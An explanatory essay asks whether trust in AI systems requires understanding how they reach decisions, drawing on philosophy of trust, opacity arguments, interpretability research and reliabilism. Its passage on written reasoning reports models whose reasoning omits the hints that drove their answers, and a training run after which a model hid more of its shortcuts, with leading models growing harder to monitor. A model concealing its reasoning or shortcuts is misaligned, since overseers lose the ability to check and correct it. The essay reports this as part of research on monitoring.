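# Does trust in AI require clarity about how it reaches its decisions?

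## What does it mean to say that trust in AI needs clarity?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems help people diagnose illness, score loan applications and make parole decisions. Many of them are machine learning models, which are programs that derive their own rules from large amounts of data. Turning an input, such as a scan, into an output, such as a diagnosis, can take billions of numerical operations. Such a system is often called a black box, because people can see what goes in and what comes out but can't easily follow what happens in between. Many lawmakers, companies and researchers assume that people will trust such a system only if they can see how it reaches its decisions. The opposing view is that people can, and may have to, trust it without seeing this.

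When a hospital uses a model to check chest scans for signs of cancer, the patient, doctor, regulator and developer all depend on it but need to know different things. The patient wants to know whether the result is right in her case, and perhaps whether the hospital bought the tool to improve her health or to save money. The doctor needs to know when to overrule the model, for example whether it tends to miss tumours in scarred lungs or whether a harmless shadow triggered today's warning. The regulator needs to know how often the model errs across many hospitals and kinds of patient, and can find out by counting errors. The developer has the most need to understand how the model works internally, because if it fails on scans from one manufacturer's machine, she has to find the cause before she can fix it.

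The model's decision pathway is the chain of internal computation from scan to diagnosis. A person has clarity about that pathway when she understands it correctly and well enough for her purpose. Clarity therefore depends on the person and comes in degrees, and an understanding that is enough for the doctor may be useless to the developer. An explanation, by contrast, is an account someone receives of why the system produced an output. It is faithful if it matches the computation that took place, but it may only sound right. Interpretability is the degree to which people can work out how a model produces its outputs, and the term also refers to the research that tries to increase it.

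### Trust, reliance and warrant

Trust is a willingness to depend on a person or system that could let you down. This is close to the usual definition in psychology, which *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) gives as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions. The risk of being let down is essential. In the formal account of Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, 2020), a loan officer can trust a credit-scoring model only if she thinks a wrong score is possible and would mind the resulting default. They conclude that an experiment that asks people whether they trust a model on a task with nothing at stake does not measure trust.

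Reliance is acting on a system's output, whether or not one trusts it. *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023) gives the example of a physician who accepts a medical model's predictions. She relies on the model, but may do so only because her hospital tells her to. In practice, trust and reliance do not always go together. Everett and colleagues describe people who say they trust a system but do not use it. They also describe a cross-cultural study in which participants said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, but shifted their judgements about equally after advice from either. So one cannot reliably infer trust from a count of users, or use from a survey of attitudes.

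Some philosophers think real trust requires that the other party be able to have goodwill or feel bound by a commitment. An AI system can do neither, so on their view we can only rely on it, as we rely on a chair. (They use "reliance" to mean dependence without any expectation of goodwill, which is narrower than the sense above.) The objection has force as a point about what a machine is, but it does not settle how people behave towards machines. Everett and colleagues cite participants who found it natural to say "I trust the AI" and odd to say "I trust the moon". The question about clarity also remains if we avoid the word "trust", because we can still ask whether a patient does well to depend on a model that neither she nor her doctor understands.

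Trustworthiness is a system's capacity to do what people trust it to do, while trust is a person's attitude, and either can exist without the other. Trust is warranted when it rests on good evidence that the system will do what the person trusts it to do. Jacovi and colleagues define this causally, so that a user's trust is warranted if changing the model's actual trustworthiness would change her trust. If she trusts a model because its interface looks expensive, her trust is unwarranted even if the model is excellent, because making its predictions worse without changing the interface would leave her trust unchanged. Their paper mentions a clinical tool whose interface raised doctors' confidence without significantly raising their accuracy.

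They also turn the definition into a test in which researchers measure a user's trust, make the model better or worse, and measure the trust again. The test suits a user who watches the model at work better than it suits the patient. She may trust the scan model because of a careful clinical trial, and if the hospital quietly replaces the model next month, her trust will not change. Her trust looks unwarranted by this test, even though she had good evidence when she read about the trial. It seems better to say that her trust was warranted, but that the trial stopped being good evidence when the hospital changed the model.

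### What people trust a system to do

People trust a system to do something in particular, so the question "Do you trust the model?" is incomplete. Jacovi and colleagues use the word "contract" for any behaviour, stated or implied, that the user expects the model to keep to. A doctor's contract might be that the model catches tumours above a certain size in adults scanned on her hospital's machines. A patient's might include keeping her scan away from insurers. Evidence that the model is accurate supports the doctor's contract but doesn't show whether the scan will be kept from insurers.

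Even "trust that the model is correct" rests on a more exact contract, because the user needs to know the pattern of the model's errors. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions and is right half the time, no better than chance. If it is right in 80 per cent of cases for one half of the population and 20 per cent for the other, a user who knows this can depend on it for the first group and ignore it for the second. Jacovi and colleagues use a case of this type (the percentages here are only illustrative) to show how an explanation can create warranted trust without changing the model's performance. But the case can also support the opposing view, because a tester who sorted the model's results by group would find the split without looking inside the model.

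Their account mainly distinguishes between intrinsic and extrinsic trust. Intrinsic trust is based on a system's reasoning, as when a patient trusts a doctor who cites respectable studies for her advice. If the patient instead trusts the doctor because of her long history of correct diagnoses, or her degree from a school known for strict examinations, the trust is extrinsic, because it is based on behaviour. Both kinds can be warranted, since good reasoning and good results are both signs of a trustworthy source.

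Intrinsic trust has two conditions. The user must understand the model's true reasoning, and that reasoning must agree with what she already thinks good reasoning looks like. A layperson may fail the second condition even when the first is easy to meet. She can follow every branch of a decision tree (a short flow chart of yes-or-no questions) for a difficult medical problem without knowing whether the branches are right, so full openness would not give her intrinsic trust. But partial clarity can still increase trust. If a user believes that the number of commas in a document should never affect a decision, she can trust the model more after learning only that it ignores commas.

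Extrinsic trust is, in effect, trust in an evaluation. Jacovi and colleagues hold that it is warranted only if passing that evaluation requires a model to be able to keep the contract. The evidence may come from test sets, the system's results in use, or experts who vouch for it.

Psychologists have also divided trust by the qualities that people look for. Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman built a self-report questionnaire for trust in robots and other agents, described in their *Measuring Human-Robot Trust with the MDMT (Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust)* (2023). They cut it from 62 items to 16. According to the HRI Scale Database's *Multidimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT)* (2024), half of the final items concern performance trust, under the headings reliable ("predictable", "consistent") and capable ("skilled", "competent"). The other half concern moral trust, under the headings sincere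 ("candid", "genuine") and ethical ("principled", "has integrity"). The division into two kinds of trust is better supported than the division into four. In *Measuring Gains and Losses in Human-Robot Trust* (2019), Ullman and Malle report an experiment with 798 participants in which all four subscales registered changes in a robot's behaviour, but two dimensions, reliable-capable and ethical-sincere, fitted the results best.

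In the hospital, performance trust is the belief that the model finds tumours, while moral trust concerns whether someone has tuned it to save money. A record of correct diagnoses does much to justify performance trust but less to justify moral trust, so the case for openness may be stronger for moral trust. A later version of the scale has five dimensions, and one of the moral ones is transparency. If a questionnaire counts seeming transparent as part of being trusted, a finding that transparency raises trust is partly true by construction.

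### The explainability thesis

*Designing for Complementarity* (Rubegni, Ayoub and colleagues, 2024) calls the assumption that clarity brings trust the explainability thesis. It defines this as the hypothesis that explainability is a suitable means of getting a stakeholder to trust an opaque AI system. A stakeholder is anyone with an interest in the system, which includes all four people in the hospital case. The definition allows for other means of gaining trust, and the paper also reports the philosopher Alex John London's counter-argument that accuracy and reliability matter more in medicine. Official statements of the idea have often been stronger than this definition.

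An influential statement of the claim that trust in AI needs clarity came from DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, which planned a programme on explainable AI in 2015 and ran it from 2017 to 2021. Its programme page, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, called explainable AI "essential" if future soldiers were to "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" their machine partners. The word "essential" makes this a claim of necessity, and "appropriately" limits it to warranted trust, since a soldier who trusts a faulty system fails DARPA's standard as much as one who ignores a good system.

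In Europe the idea entered policy through the Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI, which an independent expert group set up by the European Commission published on 8 April 2019 (Ó Fathaigh, *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, 2019). According to *Keep Trusting*, a philosophical article on whether trust in AI makes sense, the guidelines later inspired the Commission's proposal for the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI. The group wrote that explicability, its word for openness about processes, capabilities and decisions, is "crucial for building and maintaining users' trust". But in the same passage, which the online guide *Explicability* quotes at length, it conceded that a particular output cannot always be explained. The group made a large exception for such black boxes and did not rule out trusting them. It proposed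 substitutes for explanation, including traceability, audits and honest communication about what the system can do.

The strong form of the claim still appears in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, a paper by Sheh and Monteath that was posted in 2026 but draws its examples mostly from the late 2010s. They write that in many applications, people will trust AI only if it both performs well and explains its decisions, and they predict that growing obscurity will "inevitably" erode trust. The connection has also been widely studied. In *Trust in AI*, Afroogh, Akbari and colleagues (2024) sorted the 329 papers they reviewed by theme, and the largest group, 53 papers, concerned trust and explainability, transparency or interpretability. However, Everett and colleagues call the evidence that interpretability raises trust mixed.

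Part of the disagreement is about which claim is at stake. There are at least four:

1. Clarity causes trust. People who gain clarity about a system tend to trust it more.
2. Clarity is necessary for trust. Nobody trusts a system without it.
3. Clarity is sufficient for trust. Anyone who has it will trust the system.
4. Clarity is necessary for warranted trust. Without it, nobody has good enough evidence to trust.

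The claim that clarity causes trust is a matter for experiments, and a tricky one, because experimenters usually hand out explanations and an explanation may give no clarity. Sheh and Monteath accept that a service robot might do better to offer the explanation its user will accept than the true one. If the user then trusts the robot more, a plausible story has caused the trust. (For accident investigations and legal compliance they require the true account.)

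Taken literally, the claim that all trust, warranted or not, requires clarity is false. A user can trust a model because of its expensive interface, and people follow navigation apps across strange cities without knowing how the apps pick the route. Clarity is also not sufficient for trust. A doctor who gets a clear view of a bad model will rightly trust it less, which would count as a success for DARPA's purposes.

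The claim about warranted trust is the one worth arguing over, and it has two readings. The strict reading requires the person who trusts to have clarity herself. The loose reading requires only that somebody has it, perhaps an engineer or an inspector, and everyone else can rely on that person's understanding. The loose reading is much harder to dismiss than the strict one, which few people could satisfy for their own medicines or the aircraft they fly in.

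### Two scenarios and a gap in the argument

People who think trust doesn't require clarity often argue from cases where clarity is out of reach, which can happen for several reasons. Jenna Burrell, of the University of California, Berkeley, separated three kinds of opacity in *How the machine 'thinks'* (2016). The first is concealment, where a company or state keeps a system's workings secret to protect its business or to stop people from gaming the system. The second is technical illiteracy, because most people lack the specialist skill of reading and writing code. The third is a mismatch between machine learning, which adjusts a great many quantities at once, and the scale and style of human reasoning. The scan model may well be opaque in all three ways. Its developer keeps the training data private, the patient could not read the code if she had it, and the developer herself cannot say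 what most of the model's internal numbers stand for.

In principle, the owner can remedy concealment by disclosing what it knows. The other two kinds of opacity correspond to the scenarios on which the argument depends. Unexplainability is the extreme form of technical illiteracy, in which experts understand the decision pathway but cannot convey it to the public. Irreducible opacity is the extreme form of the mismatch, in which no human, not even an expert, can fully understand the pathway. Teaching or better tools may reduce the obstacles Burrell described, but the scenarios treat them as permanent. That is a much stronger claim and needs its own evidence, including any formal proof that human understanding has such a limit.

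With the scenarios in place, the argument runs as follows:

1. For some AI systems, either no human can fully understand the decision pathway, or experts can understand it but cannot convey it to the public.
2. In both cases, the public cannot have clarity about the system.
3. Therefore, the public's trust in the system does not require clarity.

The conclusion does not follow. If a bridge's supports lie too deep in the water for anyone to inspect, inspection may still be necessary for safe driving, and perhaps nobody should drive over the bridge. Similarly, a person who believes that warranted trust requires clarity can accept both premises and conclude that the public's trust in these systems is never warranted. The premises could equally support an argument for keeping such systems out of hospitals.

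A defender might answer that it is unreasonable to require what nobody can supply, but that principle applies to duties and not to evidence. A hospital has no duty to give an explanation that cannot exist. But if the only thing that could justify confidence in a model is unavailable, the confidence stays unjustified, and the hospital can still choose not to use the model.

To close the gap, the argument needs another premise between the second step and the conclusion, namely that some of the public's trust in these systems is or could be warranted without clarity. A single case of such trust would refute the claim that clarity is necessary. The conclusion depends almost entirely on this new premise, since a patient who could have studied the model's workings but never did would be as good a counterexample as one who never could. The scenarios raise the stakes, because if clarity is both necessary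 and unattainable, no amount of effort will make trust in these systems warranted.

The first two steps also have a weakness. Irreducible opacity rules out full understanding, but clarity requires only as much understanding as a person's purpose demands. A doctor who knows that the scan model relies on the tissue and not on a label in the corner of the image may have all the clarity she needs, even if she doesn't understand most of the pathway. "Nobody can fully understand it" therefore implies "nobody can have clarity" only for purposes that demand nearly full understanding.

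The two scenarios also differ in how much they could prove, even with the missing premise supplied. Under unexplainability, the experts still have clarity, and their understanding may be what warrants everyone else's trust. Such a case would refute the strict reading, on which each person must understand for herself, but not the loose reading. Only a system that nobody understands well enough, but that people still have good evidence to trust, would show that trust can be warranted without anyone having clarity.

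## Can anyone fully understand how an AI system reaches its decisions?

Many AI systems reach decisions in ways that nobody understands today. The scenario of irreducible opacity, however, requires a system that no human could ever fully understand. Whether such systems exist depends partly on what "fully" means and partly on how far research can get.

Even a developer with full access to a large AI model may not understand how it reaches its decisions. These models are neural networks, which compute their outputs by multiplying and adding numbers along a huge number of connections. Training sets the strength, or weight, of each connection. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (Duede, 2022) points out that the developer can inspect every weight. But reading a trillion weights at one per second would take about 32,000 years. *How can we trust opaque systems?* (Schuster and Boge,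 2025) describes two difficulties. There are too many weights for anyone to take in, and a single weight doesn't represent anything by itself, unlike a term in a physicist's equation that stands for mass or temperature.

### Humphreys on what a human can know

The philosopher Paul Humphreys supplied the usual definitions of opacity while writing about computer simulations. San Pedro, in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, quotes them from a 2009 paper. On the weaker definition, a process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if she does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements. These are, roughly, all the parts of the process that bear on whether she should believe its result. A process is *essentially* epistemically opaque to her if her nature makes it impossible for her to know them all. (Burrell's mismatch between machine learning and human reasoning is a variant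 of Humphreys' idea, according to *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor*.)

Only the weaker definition refers to time. If a student can't follow a proof on Monday but can on Friday, the proof was opaque to her on Monday and no longer is. Studying can't remove essential opacity, because it depends on the kind of knower she is. A process that is essentially opaque to humans might be clear to a being with more memory and speed. Irreducible opacity is therefore essential opacity for every human.

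Humphreys thought that most computer simulations are essentially opaque to us, because no person or group could in practice follow so many steps at such speed. Yet meteorologists understand their weather simulations well enough to improve them, since they wrote the equations and know where they simplified. If a process is essentially opaque to someone, they can't know all of its relevant elements, but they may still know some of them. San Pedro therefore argues that opacity comes in degrees, and that a person's own capacities limit how far it can be reduced.

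A neural network is harder to understand than a weather simulation in that its developer doesn't know even the general rules it follows. Duede borrows a distinction from the philosopher Kathleen Creel between knowing the general rules a program follows, knowing how its code or numbers carry out those rules, and knowing what happened in one particular run. Meteorologists know the general rules of their simulation because they chose them, whereas a neural network develops its rules during training. But the developer's ignorance now doesn't show that human nature prevents anyone from discovering the rules later.

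Whether someone can understand an AI system's decision also depends on how much time they have. In *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, Schliesser (2026) treats a system as opaque when the person responsible for a decision cannot survey the steps in time to act. A doctor may have minutes with a scan, while an accident investigator has months, so the same model could be opaque to the doctor but not to the investigator. Schliesser adds that even engineers may not always be able to trace the steps afterwards with today's language models (the systems behind chatbots).

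### Yampolskiy's two impossibility claims

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy goes further, offering what he calls impossibility results in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). He defines unexplainability as the impossibility of explaining certain decisions of an intelligent system in a way that is both completely accurate and comprehensible. (This differs from the scenario of that name, in which experts understand the pathway and only the public cannot.) Incomprehensibility, as he defines it, means that no human can completely understand any completely accurate explanation of certain decisions. The two definitions are nearly equivalent, since each claim implies the other if "comprehensible" means that some human can completely understand the explanation.

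Yampolskiy limits both claims to *some* decisions. He is mainly concerned with superintelligent systems acting in new and unrestricted domains, and he accepts that people can fully explain a program that plays tic-tac-toe.

His main argument starts with a mortgage lender whose system weighs a hundred facts about each applicant. Listing all hundred, with every weight in the network, would be useless to an applicant. Listing only the two most important would be readable but inaccurate, because the other 98 also contributed. He argues that a useful explanation generally has to be shorter than the model while keeping everything relevant to the decision, so explaining is a form of lossless compression, like shrinking a computer file without losing any of it. No method can shorten every possible file, because there are fewer short files than long ones, so some decisions have no explanation that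 is both complete and shorter than the model.

The mathematics is right, but it shows only that *some* files can't be compressed, and Yampolskiy doesn't show that any actual system's decisions are like those files. He also assumes too readily that everything that contributed to a decision is relevant to explaining it. Suppose the lender's system adds up points and approves anyone who reaches 60. With her missed payments and low income, an applicant could score at most 45, even with perfect marks on the other 98 facts. The explanation "Your missed payments and low income ruled out approval, whatever else was on the form" is then short and exactly true. The other facts changed her score but could not have changed the decision. Many decisions are less clear-cut, and such an explanation may be very hard to check in a large network, but that doesn't make it impossible.

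Yampolskiy also appeals to Gödel's first incompleteness theorem. Gödel proved that any consistent formal system of mathematics that is rich enough for basic arithmetic, and whose rules a computer could check, leaves some true statements unprovable. Yampolskiy maps decisions onto mathematical statements and explanations onto proofs, and concludes that some decisions have no explanation. He concedes that the mapping need not preserve the meaning of the decisions, and without that the argument fails. If a program has run and produced an output, the full record of its steps is a proof that it produces that output. The record may be far too long to read, but that doesn't affect the argument, because Gödel's theorem is about whether a proof exists.

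The theorem might matter if an explanation had to prove that a decision was *correct*. Yampolskiy himself suggests this ideal, using the example of a chess program that justifies giving up its queen by showing that the move forces checkmate in twelve moves. But proving that the move is good doesn't show how the program found it.

Yampolskiy also argues from the theory of computation. A machine with a fixed amount of memory cannot check whether brackets match in arbitrarily long expressions, but a machine with expandable memory can. He compares humans to the simpler machine and superintelligent systems to the more powerful one. However, he grants that humans with unlimited time would not be in a lower class, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply. His remaining claim is practical: people are slow and can hold only about seven items in short-term memory. That is true of one unaided person, but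 people also write things down, divide up work and build instruments. His comparison with explaining things to a small child illustrates how wide the gap between humans and these systems might be, but doesn't measure it.

None of these arguments proves that an existing AI system is beyond human understanding. The one point worth keeping is that an exact account of a very large computation may be too long for anyone to survey.

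### Counting the short accounts

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, develops the point about length with algorithmic information theory, the mathematics of how briefly one can describe something. Rao treats a model as a function from inputs to outputs, and an explanation as a simpler function that approximates it. He measures simplicity by a function's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that computes it.

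A small example shows why short exact accounts are rare. Suppose it takes 10 bits to specify a model, which allows 1,024 possible models, and an account can have at most 3 bits. There are only 15 strings that short (one empty string, two of 1 bit, four of 2 bits and eight of 3 bits). If the models all behave differently, each string can be the exact account of at most one of them, so at least 1,009 models have no exact account of 3 bits or less. Rao notes that, in general, fewer than 2 to the power of k + 1 functions have a complexity of k bits or less.

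A page of 3,000 characters, at 8 bits per character, holds 24,000 bits. A model with a trillion weights, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 16 trillion bits. Every additional bit doubles the number of possible models, and the model has almost 16 trillion more bits than the page. The share of such models that a page could describe exactly is therefore smaller than 1 in 2 to the power of 15 trillion. A million pages would hold only 24 billion bits, so the share would still be below that limit. Some sets of weights produce identical behaviour, for example when two units in the network swap places and keep their connections, but counting these duplicates as one model still leaves far more models than the pages could describe.

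Rao's "complexity gap theorem" applies the same idea to a particular model. Any explanation that is significantly simpler than the model must give a different output on at least one input. If it matched the model on every input, it would be the same function, and the model would be that simple too. The theorem is correct but weaker than it may seem, because the explanation could differ from the model on only one scan out of billions, and one that no hospital will ever take.

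For functions whose yes-or-no outputs are random, Rao makes the stronger claim that any explanation even slightly shorter than the full table of outputs must be wrong at least a quarter of the time. His proof supports this only for explanations up to about 18 per cent of the table's length. The claim is false for much longer explanations, because a standard result on lossy compression implies that one about a fifth as long as a large table can already get three quarters of the entries right. Short explanations of random functions can therefore be roughly accurate, but no better than that.

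Most possible settings of a model's weights are arbitrary and do nothing useful. Training finds rare settings that are useful, so trained models aren't random. For example, a network that has learned to add two numbers without error may have millions of weights, but "it adds the numbers" describes its outputs exactly.

Kolmogorov complexity is also a poor measure of how hard something is for a person to understand. If a chess network learned only by playing against itself, its training program, the rules of chess and the starting numbers for its random choices determine every weight. Together they describe the network exactly, and they may be far shorter than the weights, but a person who read them still wouldn't know why the network moved its knight. A telephone directory takes many bits to store but is easy to understand. The counting argument therefore establishes that most possible models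 have no short exact description, but not whether people can understand the models that developers build.

### What an approximate account can do

*Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations* (Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) describes a choice between two ways of explaining a model to a user. One is to give her the whole model and all its training data, which would be complete but incomprehensible. The other is to give her an account she can understand, which would be only approximately correct. She usually wants the approximate account.

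Suppose the hospital's scan model nearly always flags dense round spots wider than six millimetres, and that this one-sentence description predicts its result on 97 scans out of 100. The description is inexact, so it does not contradict Rao's theorem, but the doctor can still learn from it that she should look for small tumours herself. She then needs to know which three scans it gets wrong. If they are scattered at random, the description may serve her well, but if they are all from patients with scarred lungs, it will mislead her about the patients who worry her.

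An explanation can also be accurate while covering only part of a model's behaviour. Rao points out that an explanation of how a model behaves on inputs close to one particular case never needs to be more complex than an equally accurate explanation of all its behaviour, and can be much simpler. If the model's risk score varies by less than one percentage point among scans very similar to this patient's, a single number describes all of those scores to within a point. But that number tells her little about *why* she received her score. She would learn more from knowing which change to the scan would have reversed the verdict.

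Páez (2019), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, argues that people can understand an AI model through simplified models that are not strictly true of the original. Scientists often use simplifications like this. Physicists, for example, often treat gas molecules as points without size, which is false but explains a good deal about how gases behave. If Páez is right, an inexact account can still give clarity about how an AI system reaches its decisions.

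Rao's explanations only have to match a model's outputs, however, so even a perfect one may not describe how the model reaches its decisions. The scan model might really respond to a pen mark that radiographers tend to make beside large spots. The explanation "It flags large spots" would then predict its outputs well until the hospital changed its pens. Schuster and Boge describe the more general problem that researchers usually have no agreed true account of a model's workings to check an explanation against. To find out whether the model uses the spot or the pen mark, someone has to design scans that show one without the other, or examine the model's internal workings.

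### How far researchers can see inside

In 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude language models, presented a method called circuit tracing in its online publication, *Transformer Circuits Thread*. Researchers build a "replacement model" that imitates parts of the original with components that are easier to interpret. They then trace how these components affect one another on a particular prompt and draw the steps as a graph. For example, when asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, a Claude model appeared to arrive at Texas first and then at Austin. Anthropic's researchers said that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even on short prompts the method captured only a fraction of the computation. Because the graph describes the replacement model, it is accurate about the original only to the extent that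 the two work alike.

Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, have since reported an improved "lens", a tool for reading out the concepts a model represents partway through its computation. In their tests, it revealed the intermediate steps of the model's reasoning more reliably than earlier versions did, though they call the work preliminary.

The most optimistic recent claims come from Goodfire, a start-up that specialises in interpretability. One of its researchers, Nick Cammarata, argued in a 26,000-word blog post that neural networks are much more orderly than most of his field believes. *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*, describes one of his examples, a neuron (a single unit of a network) in an early image-recognition model that responded to both cars and cats. Cammarata concluded that the neuron, which had seemed to be evidence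 of disorder, was responding to a V shape that cars and cats share. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the post little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people so far understand less than 0.01 per cent of a leading model's workings. Nobody has an agreed way to measure that share, so his figure is best read as an expert's judgement that almost none of the workings are understood.

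In November 2026 Cammarata and his colleagues followed the post with *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which reports measurements on an openly available language model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. When they switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of the neuron activity they studied at each step, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9 per cent, so its predictions depend mostly on a small minority of neurons at any moment. They also had AI agents experiment on neurons and write a short description of what each one does. Given only a description, another model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy.

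Random text is an easy comparison, since even a vague description of a neuron that responds to Colorado would rule out most passages. In a harder test, the researchers used the descriptions to predict a neuron's strong activity word by word. Replacing the neuron with these predictions repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage from removing it. This is good evidence that many individual neurons are easier to understand than researchers thought, which partly answers Potts. However, the team found that some neurons still have several unrelated meanings, and even an accurate description of each neuron would not explain how thousands of them combine to produce an answer.

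Two of the largest laboratories no longer treat full understanding as their main goal. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) announced that Google DeepMind's team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving practical problems directly. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports a similar change at Anthropic, whose team had long aimed at "fully understanding the mechanisms" of neural networks. The team now concentrates on work that could help with safety within about 18 months, such as finding out why a model misbehaved. Lindsey says the change was made mainly because safety work needs these tools now, so it doesn't imply that full understanding is impossible, though it does suggest that such understanding is unlikely soon.

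### Written reasoning as a partial window

Many language models write out step-by-step reasoning before they answer. People can read this reasoning without special tools, but it is itself one of the model's outputs and can omit or misstate what led to the answer.

Researchers can test whether a model's written reasoning reveals what caused its answer by planting a cause themselves. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint at the answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25 per cent of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent. Both models are now old, and a model may omit a hint more readily than a cause that it needs many steps to work through. Still, someone who read only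 the written reasoning would usually have missed the reason for the answer.

Training can accidentally make a model's written reasoning less informative. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which engineers meant to penalise a model for taking shortcuts, but accidentally applied the penalty to its written reasoning too. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61 per cent, while the share of shortcuts that it did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. Anyone who counted only the shortcuts it mentioned would therefore have overestimated how much the model had improved.

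Written reasoning is most useful when a problem is too hard for a model to solve without it, because the text then has to carry part of the computation. Fewer problems now meet that condition. Lindsey reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of an earlier model. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) also found that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. Written reasoning, the easiest way to see what a model is doing, is therefore becoming less informative, even as researchers get better at looking inside models.

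### When a simpler model would do

Much of the opacity people worry about is avoidable, as Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). She focuses mainly on structured data, meaning tables with clearly interpretable columns such as age, income or number of previous offences. She says simple models often perform about as well as complex ones on such data once someone has prepared the columns properly.

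Her best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will offend again. A list of three rules predicts new arrests about as accurately. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. Defendants can check in a few seconds how the rules apply to them, and if they think the rules are unfair, they can see exactly what they are objecting to.

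Rudin also gives a reason to expect that such models exist in other fields. If many different models fit the same data about equally well, there is a good chance that at least one of them is simple. Yampolskiy objects that a system limited to decisions it can explain would make worse decisions. Rudin's evidence suggests that for structured data they would often be only slightly worse, or no worse at all.

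A model made of rules isn't necessarily understandable. Yampolskiy observes that anyone could in principle convert a neural network into an enormous set of "if" statements that people could read but not understand. Mattioli and colleagues accept that accurate interpretable models may be feasible, but say a complete explanation of one would usually be too much for a person to take in. That seems right for a decision tree with thousands of branches, but wrong for the three rules above.

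Rudin's case is also weaker for images and text, where the raw data are pixels or words, with no column for a feature such as "tumour". She and her colleagues have built image classifiers that compare parts of a picture with stored examples, and these comparisons explain the result, so even with such data, accuracy does not always require opacity. But no interpretable model can do nearly as many things as the largest language models.

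### Which systems fit the premise

People can fully understand how a tic-tac-toe program or a short list of rules reaches its decisions. They may be unable to do so for many of the models now used to score loans or estimate the risk of reoffending, but the lender or court could often replace such a model with one that people can follow. In those cases, the opacity results from a choice about which model to buy.

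The premise is much more plausible for large neural networks, including the bigger image models and all the leading language models. If full understanding means knowing every relevant step, nobody can have it, because there are too many steps. This is well established, but it was already true of weather simulations. In addition, nobody today understands a leading language model well enough to explain most of what it does.

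Nobody has shown that this second kind of ignorance is permanent. Schliesser regards opacity as a design feature of current language models, but declined to rule out that their internal steps will become easier to audit. AI agents can already describe far more neurons than any human team could. If agents eventually trace and summarise whole pathways, people will have approximate accounts of systems they could never have studied by hand, but they will have to decide whether to trust the agents. Researchers could also fall behind, because the models they study keep changing. Yampolskiy may be right that some decisions of a future superintelligence would be beyond human understanding, but his case rests on analogies.

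It is therefore unproven that an AI system can be irreducibly opaque in the sense the argument about trust requires, which is that no human could ever understand it well enough for the purpose at hand. However, this makes little difference to a hospital that has to decide this year whether to use a model nobody yet understands.

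## If no one understands a system, what can trust in it rest on?

A hospital can find out how often a scan model is right without knowing how it works. The hospital collects old scans from patients whose diagnosis later became certain, runs the model on them and counts the errors. If the model makes no errors on 3,000 scans, the hospital can be 95 per cent confident that the true error rate is below about one in 1,000, because a model with a higher rate would have less than a 5 per cent chance of making no errors on that many scans. This reasoning applies to any process, however opaque, as long as the test cases are a fair sample of future cases.

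### Reliability instead of understanding

The philosophical theory behind such reasoning is process reliabilism, which Alvin Goldman set out in 1979. According to the theory, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that mostly produces true beliefs. For example, people were justified in believing what they saw long before anyone knew how the eye works.

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, applied this theory to computer simulations and called the result computational reliabilism. They treat the steps of a computation as the steps of an argument for its result, but they don't require anyone to check every step, because scientists would then not be justified in believing most of their simulations. Instead, they look for evidence outside the computation. One source is verification and validation, which test whether the program solves its equations correctly and whether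 the results match the real world. Another is robustness analysis, which tests whether the results hold when the assumptions change. They also count the history of a simulation's successes and failures, and the knowledge of experts, who can often recognize an absurd result.

The theory suits simulations better than neural networks. Nobody wrote the rules that a scan model follows, so there are no equations to check its calculations against. The case for trusting it therefore depends more on its results.

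Durán (2025) nonetheless extends the theory to machine learning in *Beyond transparency*. He sorts "reliability indicators" into three types: the technical performance of the algorithm, the scientific practice around it, and the social process through which a community comes to accept it as reliable. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) includes public debate and stress-testing in the social type because they let people contest and correct a claim of reliability.

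For Durán, reliability is a tendency to be right across an appropriate range of cases, and a good score may be poor evidence of it. In 2016 the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network on more than 1,850 identity photographs. About 1,120 showed people with no criminal conviction, and the rest showed people who had been convicted or were wanted. Given one photograph from each group, the network could pick out the convicted or wanted person about 95 per cent of the time. When they retrained it with random labels, its accuracy fell to 48 per cent, which suggests that it had found a real difference between the two sets. Durán argues that this did not justify believing that a particular person was a criminal, and points out that researchers can manufacture high accuracy through their choice of data and settings.

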